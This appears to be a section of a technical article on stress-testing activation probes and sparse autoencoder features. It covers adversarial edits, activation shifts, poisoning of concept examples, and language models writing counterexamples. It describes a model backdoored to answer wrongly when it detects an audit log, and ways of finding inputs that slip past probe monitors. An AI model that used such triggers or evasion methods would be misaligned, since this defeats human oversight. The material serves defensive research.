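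### Why the highest score may be a correct one

All these methods look for a high score, but a high score is not a disagreement. In the earlier truth-and-likelihood example, the score was

s = a·t + (1 − a)·l

where t stands for truth, l for likelihood and a for the probe's weight on truth. The highest possible score is 1, for a statement that is both true and likely. This holds for every a, so a perfect maximiser would return something like "Paris is in France" whether the probe had learned truth or mostly likelihood.

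Graham and colleagues showed that this can happen with a real probe. They fine-tuned a model to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a system log suggesting that someone was auditing it. EPO failed to recover this trigger when its only objective was to make the wrong answers more likely. They then trained a linear probe to detect the trigger and used EPO to optimise prompts along the probe's direction. The resulting prompts were much closer to the intended trigger and made the model answer wrongly in nearly 100% of cases. This is good evidence that the probe responds to the trigger, but it doesn't show what else the probe responds to.

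Maximising the score can still reveal that a name is badly wrong. In the same paper, one sparse autoencoder feature had a misleading automatic description and in fact responded mostly to the number "1". GPT-4o wrote prompts from the description and the top dataset examples, but these failed to activate the feature strongly. The EPO methods succeeded because they used only the feature's actual response. For another feature, the top dataset examples suggested recent celebrities, but EPO got stronger activations with famous people from the past, so the examples had made the concept look too narrow.

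A probe that has learned a mixture of the intended concept and a correlate is more difficult to catch. The search has to reward a high score and penalise the presence of the concept:

maximise s(x) − λ·c(x)

Here c(x) is a stand-in for the concept, such as another classifier's score, which a computer can evaluate thousands of times. The judge only has to examine the results.

How good does the stand-in have to be? Suppose that c is itself a mixture, with weight a′ on truth instead of a. With λ = 1, the objective simplifies to

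s − c = (a − a′)·(t − l)

If a′ is larger than a, the maximum is at t = −1 and l = +1, a false but likely statement such as a popular myth. For a = 0.3 and a′ = 0.7, the myth scores +0.4 on the probe and −0.4 on the stand-in. The stand-in is far from perfect, but it depends less on likelihood than the probe does, which is enough for the search to find the myth. If a′ = a, the objective is zero everywhere and can't distinguish between inputs. If a′ is smaller than a, the search returns a true but unlikely statement, which can't be a false positive because the concept is present.

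Subtraction can also favour an input on which the two classifiers agree. Suppose one input has s = 10 and c = 3, and another has s = 2 and c = −2. With λ = 1, the first gets 7 and the second gets 4, so the search selects the first, even though both classifiers detect the concept in it. Only the second is a disagreement. A larger λ would fix this case, but it is better to control the two scores separately, and vision scientists have developed two ways to do so.

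### Maximum differentiation

*Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) presents a method for comparing computer models that predict how people perceive something, such as the quality of an image. Even a database of millions of images would cover almost none of the possible ones, so the method uses the models to determine the test images. It holds one model's output fixed while pushing the other's as high and as low as possible, then swaps the roles. People compare the two images in each resulting pair. If they can easily see a difference in quality, the model that gave both images the same value is wrong.

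They illustrate the method with a bright square on a darker background. One model predicts that the perceived contrast is the square's brightness minus the background's, and the other predicts that it is this difference divided by the background's brightness. Suppose brightness can range from 1 to 100, the background is 10 and the square is 20. The first model gives a contrast of 10 and the second gives 1.

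| What stays fixed | One extreme | Other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Difference = 10 | 1 and 11, ratio 10 | 90 and 100, ratio 0.11 |
| Ratio = 1 | 1 and 2, difference 1 | 50 and 100, difference 50 |

If people see very different contrasts in the first row and nearly equal ones in the second, the ratio model is better. A random pair of stimuli would usually distinguish between the models much less clearly.

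For images there is no such formula, so Wang and Simoncelli used gradients. At each step they take the gradient of the model they want to change and remove the part that lies along the gradient of the model they want to hold still:

g = g₂ − ((g₂·g₁)/(g₁·g₁))·g₁

A small step along g changes the second model's output and leaves the first model's almost unchanged. A small correction then removes any drift.

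The study compared mean squared error, the average squared difference between an image's pixels and the original's, with SSIM, an index that compares local structure. Five people, one of them an author, judged 200 pairs of images made from ten photographs at ten levels of distortion. The two images in a pair had either equal mean squared error or equal SSIM. At low distortion, people could not tell the images in either kind of pair apart. At medium and high distortion, images with equal mean squared error were much easier to tell apart than images with equal SSIM, so SSIM was the better model. It was still not a good model, because some images with equal SSIM also differed visibly, and people disagreed about which of them looked worse.

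The same idea applies to a probe. One could hold the stand-in's verdict at "absent" and raise the probe's score as far as possible, which is the harder version of the false-positive search. Or one could hold the probe's score fixed and vary the stand-in's verdict. If a plainly true statement and a plainly false one had the same "truth" score, that would show that the probe misses something, even if the score itself were not unusual.

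Wang and Simoncelli note that their procedure can get stuck before it reaches the true extreme. A failure to see any difference within a pair may therefore be uninformative, but a difference that people do see is a valid result however the search found it.

Later versions choose test images instead of constructing them. *Group MAD Competition* (Ma et al.) compares 16 image-quality models on pairs selected automatically from 94,880 distorted images. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) applies the idea to image classifiers and searches a large set of unlabelled images for those on which the classifiers disagree most. Only the selected images need a human label, so the set can be as large as the available computing power allows. This approach would suit text probes well, since it needs no gradients and every input comes from a real source.

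### Controversial stimuli

In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) asked which image classifiers most resemble human vision. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell, because a network can be very accurate on ordinary photographs while using features people don't notice. The paper's example is a network that tells pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image. This works because owners photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment.

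They constructed images that one classifier recognises as, say, a 7 and not a 3, while another recognises them as a 3 and not a 7. An image's controversiality is the smallest of four numbers:

min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

where p_A(7) is the probability that classifier A gives to there being a 7 in the image. The minimum is high only if all four numbers are, so great confidence from one classifier can't make up for agreement from the other. For two probes of a single concept, the formula would reduce to min{p_A, 1 − p_B}. If both probes give an input a probability of 0.9, it scores 0.1. If the second gives 0.2 instead, it scores 0.8.

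No one needs to know the right answer during the search. The classifiers contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong, and a person can look at the finished image and determine which. By contrast, a search that makes only small changes to an existing input relies on the assumption that those changes leave the right answer unchanged.

In the first experiment, 30 people rated 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits, giving a probability for each digit in each image. Golan and colleagues compared these ratings with the outputs of nine classifiers. Images designed to make two standard classifiers disagree usually looked meaningless to people, although each classifier confidently and wrongly identified a digit. Even a network trained on many images without digits made this mistake. The classifier that best predicted people's ratings learns what images of each digit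 look like, not only how to tell the digits apart.

The second experiment used small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, seven classifiers and 60 people. A network that combined both kinds of learning predicted people's answers best. In both experiments, other people's answers were a better predictor than any classifier.

The models ranked differently on ordinary test images, where the winner of the first experiment did worse than the standard classifiers and a standard network did best in the second experiment. Similarly, one probe can look better than another on held-out examples but worse on inputs where the two disagree. An investigator choosing between them should know which kind of input matters for the intended use.

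The method also works for text. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) searched for pairs of sentences where two language models strongly disagreed about which sentence was more probable. It either picked the sentences from a corpus or made them by changing natural sentences step by step. People then judged which sentence was more probable, and their answers separated models that had otherwise seemed equally good.

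Looking for inputs on which two probes disagree is an easy way to find candidates but, as Golan and colleagues point out for image models, it misses inputs on which both make the same mistake. Two "truth" probes trained on the same examples with different random seeds will probably share much of their dependence on likelihood. Comparing probes trained on different datasets, with different correlates, is more promising.

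### Inputs that a judge can classify

Each of these searches ends with a judgement about whether the concept is present, but some optimised inputs make that judgement impossible. For example, a string of word fragments in four languages is neither honest nor deceptive. If a deception probe scores it highly, calling this a false positive requires deciding that gibberish never contains deception.

Fluency therefore has a different purpose here than in the ADAPT experiments, where raters already had an explanation of the feature and could recognise its pattern in gibberish. Here, a judge has to decide whether the intended concept is present, which usually requires a meaningful text. Graham and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between cross-entropy and human ratings of fluency on a sample, though very low cross-entropy often means that the text just repeats a word.

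For a truth probe, however, a fluency penalty can hide the counterexamples. Likelihood is the suspected correlate, and H measures how unlikely the text is, so penalising H pushes the search towards likely statements. This makes popular myths easier to find and accurate reports of freak accidents harder to find. A threshold would do less harm, and ADAPT already has an option to penalise only the cross-entropy above a chosen value. With that value set near the upper end of the range for ordinary text, the search could still reach surprising statements while avoiding gibberish.

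Fluent text can also raise a score through a shortcut. In one task, Graham and colleagues used EPO to change a sentence in a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that the model would call the plan "rash". EPO added "shingles" and "fever", which made "rash" more likely in its medical sense. A search against a probe for recklessness might produce similar text, in which a judge would rightly find nobody reckless. This could reveal a fault in the probe or only an ambiguity in the word, depending on how one interprets the counterexample.

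### What happens below the top scores

The highest-scoring input can also misrepresent what a direction usually responds to. Thompson and colleagues warn that the strongest prompts may not be representative. For instance, many unrelated prompts give their "example" neuron activations of up to about 5. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) is about the unreliability of feature visualisations in general.

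Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much the top of the range matters. They switched off each neuron in ResNet-50, an image classifier, one at a time, and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image of a standard test set. They then calculated how much of a neuron's total effect came from the images that activated it most:

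| Images that activate the neuron most | Average share of its total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The top-activating images matter more than average, but most of the effect comes from images with lower activations, which can be very different. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to animals that looked like dogs. An investigator who saw only the top images would have missed the animals.

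These figures are for neurons in an image model and for natural images, so they don't carry over directly to optimised text. A probe also has no effect on the network it reads unless someone connects it to something. But the concern about range applies to probes too. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever s(x) > 0 treats scores of 0.5 and 50 the same, and if ordinary traffic mostly produces small scores, most false alarms will come from small scores. A planning process that uses the direction as its goal would instead push the score as high as it can.

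If the probe is used as a monitor, an investigator could borrow from maximum differentiation by holding the probe's score within a band just above the threshold and searching there for inputs where the stand-in is most confident that the concept is absent. If the probe is used as a goal, the investigator should run the same search at the highest probe scores they can reach.

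## Small changes to inputs and direct changes to activations

Feature visualisation builds an input from scratch, so the judge has to work out what the result means. Another search method starts from a real case, such as a headline plainly about business, and looks for the smallest change that makes the probe and the concept disagree. The judge already knows the right answer for the original input and only has to decide whether the change altered that answer.

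Investigators can also skip the input and change the activation directly. This is much easier, but the result is harder to interpret.

### Oversensitivity and excessive invariance

A probe is oversensitive if its answer changes even though the concept remains present or remains absent, and excessively invariant if its answer stays the same when the concept appears or disappears.

In the truth-and-likelihood example, the probe with a = 0.3 mostly measures likelihood and has both faults. Suppose "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is both true and likely, so it scores +1. Replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" makes the sentence false, but it is still likely because the mistake is common, so it scores +0.4. The probe still classifies it as true, which is excessive invariance. Rewriting the original sentence in a contorted word order keeps it true but makes it unlikely, so it scores −0.4. The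 probe then classifies it as false, which is oversensitivity.

A single counterexample can illustrate either fault, depending on where the search began. "Wagga Wagga is the capital of Australia" is false and unlikely, so it scores −1. Replacing "Wagga Wagga" with "Sydney" leaves the sentence false but raises the score to +0.4, which is evidence of oversensitivity. The same Sydney sentence was evidence of invariance when the search started from Canberra. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) made this point about image classifiers in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*.

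At the time, most research on adversarial examples looked for oversensitivity, usually faint noise that changed a classifier's answer. Jacobsen and colleagues showed how severe the opposite fault could be, in which a classifier keeps its answer even though the content of the image has changed. They built an image classifier that can run backwards, from its final layer to an image. Only 1,000 of the numbers in the final layer determine the classification. The researchers combined those 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from a second, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect in a standard network, ResNet-152.

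They blame the usual training objective, which rewards a classifier for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all the available evidence. Probes are usually trained with the same kind of objective.

### The trade-off in image classifiers

Reducing one fault can make the other worse. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied classifiers of handwritten digits trained to keep the same answer under any change up to a fixed size. One way to measure that size is the largest change to any single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

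This training assumes that no change within the limit turns one digit into another. For each image, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that turns it into a different digit. If the limit is below ε*, the classifier may still misclassify images after larger changes that don't matter to people. If it is above ε*, training forces the classifier to give the original label to an image that now shows a different digit.

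Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes to images of digits that stay within a per-pixel limit but alter the digit people see. Their automatic method found a similar training image of another digit, rotated or shifted it to fit, and moved the original image towards it within the limit. One of them also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. With a limit of 0.4 per pixel, the automatic method changed the digit people saw in 37% of cases, and hand editing changed it in 88%.

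Next, they compared classifiers on the images that people now labelled differently. With the limit at 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with the new labels on 51% of the images. A network called Binary-ABS, one of the hardest to fool with noise, agreed on 8%. Networks trained to withstand larger changes agreed with people less often.

The most striking case was a classifier whose developers had proved that, for 87% of the test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel would alter its correct answer. The proof was sound, but on the 50 hand-edited images the classifier's answers matched people's only 12% of the time, because it kept its original answer when the edits had changed the digit.

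These results are for small images of digits, the only images on which classifiers could then withstand large changes. The trade-off arises when someone uses a simple measure of distance in place of difference in meaning. It doesn't apply to every classifier, since one that matched human judgement perfectly would have neither fault.

The builder of a probe for "this company is cutting jobs" could make the same mistake with text by retraining the probe so that no one-word edit changed its answer. The probe would then have to give the same answer to "Colgate will cut jobs" and "Colgate will not cut jobs".

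### One-token changes to sparse autoencoder features

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for both faults in language models. They imagine a perfect map from each text x to a list c of all the concepts in it, with their strengths. The sparse autoencoder gives its own list z of unit values for the same text. The two lists mismatch if either of these things happens:

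- Two texts have nearly the same concepts but very different unit values: d_c(c₁, c₁′) < ε_c and d_z(z₁, z₁′) > δ_z.
- Two texts have very different concepts but nearly the same unit values: d_c(c₁, c₂) > δ_c and d_z(z₁, z₂) < ε_z.

Here d_c and d_z are distances between lists, and the four thresholds define "nearly the same" and "very different". The first condition describes oversensitivity and the second excessive invariance.

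Nobody can compute c, so Li and colleagues replace d_c with the edit distance d_x, which is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. This gives two optimisation problems:

- Maximise d_z(z₁, z₁′) over texts x₁′ with d_x(x₁, x₁′) ≤ ε_x.
- Minimise d_z(z₁, z₂) over texts x₂ with d_x(x₁, x₂) ≥ δ_x.

In practice, they solve the second problem by choosing an unrelated text x₂ in advance and looking for a small edit of x₁ that makes its unit values resemble those of x₂. If the two texts are six edits apart, a version of x₁ with one edit is still at least five edits from x₂.

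The distance d_z depends on which units are most active:

d_z(z, z′) = 1 − |I_k(z) ∩ I_k(z′)| / k

I_k(z) is the set of the k most active units, where k is the number of units active on the target text. If two texts share two of their five most active units, the overlap is 40% and the distance is 0.6. In separate tests, the search tries only to switch one chosen unit on or off.

Li and colleagues searched with a version of GCG, the token-swapping method described earlier. For a text of n tokens, they ran n searches that each replaced a different single token and one that added a token at the end, then averaged the results. They read the activation after adding the words "The previous sentence is about", so that it would reflect the text's topic.

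They tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion, using sparse autoencoders with up to about 131,000 units. They used four datasets, each with two contrasting groups of texts: business and sports headlines, sentences about art and about science, positive and negative film reviews, and harmful and harmless requests. For each combination of dataset, model and autoencoder, they selected 200 pairs of texts with little initial overlap.

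Some of their most successful edits were:

| Original text | Replacement | Overlap measured with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Federated sales decline in August" | "sales" → "defenses" | A sports headline | 27.1% | 61.3% |
| "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" | "Depot" → "UITableView" | The original headline | 100% | 23.8% |
| A sentence about the ethics of aesthetics | "ethics" → "Hypothesis" | The original sentence | 100% | 17.6% |

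On average, changing one token nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text. Searches that only minimized overlap with the original text reduced it to between 20% and 30%. The search could switch on or off more than 60% of the individual units selected for testing, and about 90% in the tests that switched units off. It consistently failed to switch on the units that were least active on the original text, probably because many of them never activate. The averages understate the worst case because they include token positions where a change had little effect.

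Some of the edits seem to reveal clear errors in the feature. One unit responded to verbs such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In a sentence about a man who hurled a radio at a post, changing an earlier "several times" to "Mesozoic times" switched this unit off at "hurled". The verb still meant the same thing, so this is a false negative if we take the unit's name at face value.

The headline about Federated, a chain of department stores, is less clear because "Federated defenses decline in August" could well be about sport. Its greater overlap with a sports headline may therefore be partly correct. Adding a programming term like "UITableView" to a headline about profits also introduces a new subject, which an accurate list of concepts should include. The overlap score can't separate these correct responses from errors because it doesn't measure which concepts are present.

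### When one token changes the meaning

The tests rely on an explicit assumption that edit distance tracks meaning. Li and colleagues assume that there are two positive constants, L₁ and L₂, such that every pair of texts satisfies

L₁·d_x ≤ d_c ≤ L₂·d_x

The number of token edits between two sentences is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. "Colgate will not cut jobs" is one edit away from "Colgate will cut jobs" but means the opposite. A paraphrase of the second sentence, such as "The toothpaste maker plans layoffs", may be six edits away from it and mean almost the same. Suppose the distance in meaning is 10 for the negation and 0.6 for the paraphrase. Then L₂, the upper bound on the change in meaning per edit, must be at least 10, and L₁, the lower bound, can be at most 0.1. Even the tightest of these bounds would allow a one-token edit to change the meaning by anything from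 0.1 to 10.

The assumption can be true and still be useless. There are only finitely many texts up to a given length, so if no two of them have exactly the same concepts, some pair of constants will satisfy it. But the experiment needs the two constants to be close together, which negation makes impossible.

A better general measure of distance is unlikely to solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that always places inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one could keep a single labelled example of each class and classify every new input without error by giving it the class of the nearest example. A distance this accurate for the intended concept would therefore already provide a perfect judge of that concept.

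The alternative is to restrict the edits to ones that should preserve the concept and have the judge check the results. Li and colleagues did something similar in another test, where GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The overlap with the original fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and autoencoder, but none of the individual units selected for the test switched on or off.

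The lower overlap is not necessarily a fault, since some units may represent particular words rather than meanings that synonyms share. The result for individual units is more informative about named features, and suggests that ordinary rewording rarely disturbs a strongly active feature, even though a token chosen by a search often can.

Li and colleagues also trained linear probes on the models' activations to detect one broad concept in each dataset, such as whether a headline was about business. They tested each probe on 600 texts altered by the search. The false negative rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and by at most 1.8 for business headlines. So the activations usually still contained information about the broad topic after many features had changed.

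The comparison does not show that linear probes are much more reliable than sparse autoencoder features. The search optimised the edits to change the features, not the probes' scores, so a search that targeted the probes might change those scores more. The comparison also included only texts where the concept was originally present, so it did not measure false positives.

### The smallest shift that flips a linear probe

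It is much easier to flip a linear probe by changing the activation than by changing the text. Suppose an input has the activation h, and we want the smallest shift d that brings the probe to its threshold:

w·(h + d) + b = 0

This requires w·d = −(w·h + b). The product w·d can't be larger in size than ‖w‖·‖d‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, and it only reaches that size if d points along w or directly against it. The shortest possible shift therefore has length

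|w·h + b| / ‖w‖

and is given by d = −((w·h + b)/‖w‖²)·w.

For example, let w = (3, 4), b = 0 and h = (2, 1). The score is 3·2 + 4·1 = 10 and the length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the smallest shift that brings the score to 0 has length 10/5 = 2. That shift is d = −(10/25)·(3, 4) = (−1.2, −1.6), which moves the activation to (0.8, −0.6). The new score is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, and any further shift in the same direction makes it negative.

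A shift at right angles to w doesn't change the score. Adding any multiple of (4, −3) to h leaves the score at 10, because 3·4 + 4·(−3) = 0. If the network encodes part of the intended concept along (4, −3), this probe can't detect that part.

The same calculation works for every linear probe with at least one nonzero weight, and from every starting activation. Even a probe that matched its concept on every possible input could be flipped this way, so the flip is not evidence that the probe has learned the wrong concept. Whether the shift reveals an error depends on whether any input produces the shifted activation and, if so, whether the concept is present in that input.

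An edit can flip the probe only if it moves the activation at least as far as the shift, which has length 2 in the example. An investigator who has measured how far each edit in a group moves the activation can therefore rule out those that move it less than this.

### Which activations an input can produce

A language model has a finite vocabulary and a limit on prompt length, so it accepts a finite number of prompts. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and token, so only finitely many points in activation space are reachable by any prompt.

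Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under common conditions, different prompts give different activations at the last token with probability one. The conditions include random starting weights, smooth operations inside the network, and a finite number of ordinary training steps. They also made billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same activation.

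SipIt is a method for recovering a prompt from its activations at every token position. It tries possible first tokens until one produces the observed activation, keeps that token, then repeats this for each later position. If a real prompt could produce an altered sequence of activations, SipIt would recover that prompt's text for a judge to read.

Many altered activations cannot be produced by any text. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) studies steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations as it runs. This vector is often the average activation on one group of prompts minus the average on another, which is also the direction w in the crudest method of fitting a probe. The paper proves that, with probability one, no prompt produces the steered activation exactly. One could choose a vector that matches another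 prompt's activation at one token, but the activations would then almost surely differ at the next.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour under steering is not evidence that a prompt could cause the same behaviour. This is a sensible warning for anyone testing a probe, but their theorem only shows that steering usually moves activations to points that no prompt reaches exactly. Moving an activation by a billionth of a unit would usually do the same, and a difference that small is unimportant. There is better evidence of a real gap from experiments with three language models, in which two search methods found no prompt that came close to the steered activations, although a better search might have found a closer match.

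A prompt can be a counterexample to a probe without producing the exact activation that the smallest shift leads to. In the example with w = (3, 4), that activation is (0.8, −0.6), and there may be no prompt that produces it. But if some prompt produces (1, −1), its score is 3 − 4 = −1, which is below the threshold. If the judge finds the concept in that prompt, the prompt is a false negative. Many prompts will have negative scores because they don't contain the concept, so the search has to find one that does.

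An investigator can use a shifted activation as the target of an input search, much as Li and colleagues used the features of an unrelated text. The investigator looks for prompts whose activations are close to the target and shows them to the judge. Until the investigator finds such a prompt, the shift shows only where the probe's threshold lies.

### Searching over recognisable features

Changing single tokens or pixels often produces inputs that reveal little about the mistake they cause. A more helpful finding would be that a classifier confuses bees with flies when the picture contains coloured circles. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) describes a search that can produce such findings.

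One search method uses an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. The search changes the numbers inside the generator instead of the pixels, so the results tend to contain recognisable shapes and objects. It inserts the generated patch into photographs and optimises it until a classifier, here ResNet-50, gives a chosen wrong answer. The patch has to work across many photographs, positions and distortions, which makes it less likely to exploit an accident of one image. Optional penalties encourage the patch to look realistic and not to resemble the wrong answer. If the wrong answer is "fly", for example, a patch that looks like a fly would be poor evidence that the classifier mistakes other things for flies.

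Patches that made the classifier label bees as flies contained coloured circles, which suggested that colourful balls near a bee lead the classifier to label it a fly. But the patches might have worked through some pattern that people didn't notice, so Casper and colleagues tested the explanation by pasting an ordinary picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

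This second step would also be useful for probes. The search suggests a correlate that people can name, and a natural example then tests it without the optimised input. The evidence here shows that such mistakes exist but not that they are common, because for most of these tests the team tried up to ten natural objects and displayed the six photographs, out of 50, on which the chosen object had the largest effect.

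*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, a later benchmark by Casper, Li and colleagues, tested whether this kind of search can find known mistakes. They trained 12 faulty associations into an image classifier, one of which made it more likely to label any picture containing a fork as a cicada. People then looked at the images each search method produced and chose which of eight pictures those images resembled. Of seven existing methods, the feature-level search was the most helpful on average, though all seven left considerable room for improvement. Someone building a probe could run a similar check by adding a known correlate to the training examples and seeing whether the search finds it.

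### Changing the examples that define a concept

A search can also target the probe's training examples. This matters because a few dozen examples often define a concept, and everyone who later uses the probe depends on them.

Brown and Kvinge's *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* studies TCAV, a method that measures how much a concept influences an image classifier. TCAV fits a linear probe to separate pictures of the concept, such as stripes, from random pictures. It then calculates whether moving an activation along the probe's direction would make the classifier more confident in a label such as "zebra".

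"Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification" describes an attack that alters each pixel of the concept pictures by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels, to bring the pictures' activations closer to the average for a different concept. A person would still see corgis in the altered corgi pictures, but a probe fitted to them learned a direction closer to "honeycombed". TCAV then reported that corgis were important for recognising honeycombs. In another test, altering the pictures of stripes made stripes seem unimportant for recognising zebras. Pictures altered using one network often misled TCAV on other networks as well.

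The classifier and the photographs it classified stayed the same in all of these tests. A search that only tested new inputs on the finished probe might find that the probe responded to honeycombs, but it would not reveal that the training examples caused the fault. To find the cause, an investigator has to inspect those examples or refit the probe to a fresh set.

Random noise also had a large effect, so deliberate tampering may not be the main concern. Brown and Kvinge used the concept pictures to guide a form of feature visualisation and measured how much the resulting images changed. Two runs with different clean pictures were 0.26 apart. Runs with random noise added to the concept pictures were 1.14 to 1.21 from the clean runs, compared with 1.34 to 1.39 for the deliberate changes. Builders can test for this weakness with little effort by refitting a probe to noisy copies of its examples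 and checking whether its direction and its answers on a fixed set of test cases stay roughly the same.

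## Language models as authors and judges of test cases

Token optimisation often produces text that a judge can't classify, and small edits stay close to cases that somebody has already written. A language model can write whole new test cases in ordinary prose. Blandfort and Graham (2025), in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, describe a search that uses one language model as the author and another as the judge:

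1. The author model reads a short description of the probe and writes a few conversations that it expects the probe to get wrong, looking either for false positives or for false negatives.
2. The probe scores each conversation.
3. The judge reads each conversation without seeing the score and decides whether the concept is present.
4. The author model learns which conversations succeeded, with a brief reason for each, and writes the next batch with the whole history in view.

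After the last round, the author model summarises which ideas worked and which failed.

The results are readable, and the summary includes possible explanations for the errors that an investigator can test, whereas a prompt from GCG comes with no explanation. The search needs only the probe's scores, not gradients. The investigator can also restrict it to one setting, such as a medical chatbot talking to patients.

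In exchange, the search is much narrower. Blandfort and Graham's author models wrote only five conversations per round for 20 rounds. Such a search can also only find errors in situations that the author model writes about.

### A probe for high-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced a type of probe meant to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm or large benefits. To test this type of probe, Blandfort and Graham trained their own on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.91 on the original test sets, where 1 would be perfect.

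Four models took turns as the author, and a chat version of OpenAI's GPT-5 was always the judge. The table shows what percentage of each author's conversations were counterexamples according to the judge:

| Author model | False negatives, first round | False negatives, second half | False positives, first round | False positives, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.0% | 63.6% | 20.0% | 88.0% |
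| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 11.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0% | 22.5% | 0.0% | 21.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 7.3% |

These rates measure how often the author models succeeded, not how often the probe errs on ordinary conversations. Once GPT-5 found an idea that worked, it could write many variations, so the 88% could come from only a few distinct faults. The first-round figures are also very rough, because they come from five runs of five conversations each, and 8% is only two of those 25. Still, the rise from the first round to the second half shows that GPT-5 found patterns in the probe's errors that it could reuse.

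The false positives suggest that the probe relies partly on topic and vocabulary. It fired on a classroom exercise, clearly marked as fictional, about how a government might respond to a financial crisis. A similar probe on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, fired when a user mentioned the legal terms in the licence for a $0.99 set of drawing-app brushes and asked whether the set was safe to buy.

In the other direction, the Llama probe missed a request for a short, neutral note asking hospital staff to pause programming pain pumps because the devices didn't match the orders. A mistake here could injure patients, but the wording isn't alarming.

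Both errors would be expected from a probe that had learned a mixture of high stakes and alarming language, which usually occur together. However, the examples were selected, and they differ from typical conversations in several ways at once. To find out whether the legal terms caused the false positive about the brushes, an investigator would need to test the same purchase without those terms, as in a confounder test.

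Restricting the setting made false positives harder to find. On the Qwen probe, GPT-5's success rate for false positives fell from 67.6% to an average of 31.8% when every conversation had to fit one of five scenarios, such as financial decisions or mental health problems. For false negatives, it fell only from 85.0% to 76.2%. Someone who plans to use a probe in a single setting should therefore search in that setting, since many errors from an unrestricted search may never occur there.

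Repeated runs often gave very different results. In one run against the Llama probe, 78% of Gemma's conversations were false negatives, but in two other runs it found none. Someone who had run the search once might have reported either a serious fault or none. Blandfort and Graham found that author models usually settled on a strategy in the first three rounds and then kept to it, so they recommend several runs instead of one long one. If each run has a one-in-three chance of finding a fault, the chance that five independent runs all miss it is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%.

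### What the author model doesn't think of

The high-stakes probe's developers had already reported some of its faults, which gives a rough test of how complete this search was. They had reported that the probe could miss serious matters inside everyday talk. Llama-3.3-70B exposed this fault again with a conversation about finding a new hobby to cope with a recent diagnosis, which the probe scored at only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The developers had also reported that humour and ethically coded language could mislead the probe, but Blandfort and Graham didn't see any of the four author models use either.

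*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) provides more systematic evidence about what author models leave out. Its main experiments measured how many conversations written by language models are needed to train a probe for each of three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply is harmful to a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each concept had four to six kinds of test conversations. For high-stakes situations, these were chatbot conversations, clinical documents, dialogues between doctors and patients, and requests to software tools.

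A probe typically needed only 7 to 17 examples of one kind to make half of its eventual improvement on that kind, whichever concept it was learning. The concepts differed in how well training on one kind carried over to the others. On real conversations, high-stakes probes trained on one kind had a median AUROC of 0.87 on the other kinds, while instruction-following probes had a median of 0.59, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

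Checkervarty offers a rule for how many times more examples a probe needs when the training set mixes all the kinds:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

K is the number of kinds and T is the AUROC on the other kinds. If training carries over perfectly, T = 1 and R = 1. If it doesn't carry over at all, T = 0.5 and R = K, because the probe has to learn each kind separately. For instruction-following, K = 6 and T = 0.59, so R = 1 + 2·5·0.41 = 5.1, and the measured value was 4.7. For high-stakes situations, K = 4 and T = 0.87, so R = 1.8, and the measured value was 1.5. On individual kinds of real conversation, the rule's prediction was within a factor of two of the measured value in 12 of 14 cases.

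Where T is low, a probe that works well on one kind of conversation may fail on another, so the author model has to try every kind during the search. An investigator can measure T before starting the search, using conversations written by a language model and sorted by kind.

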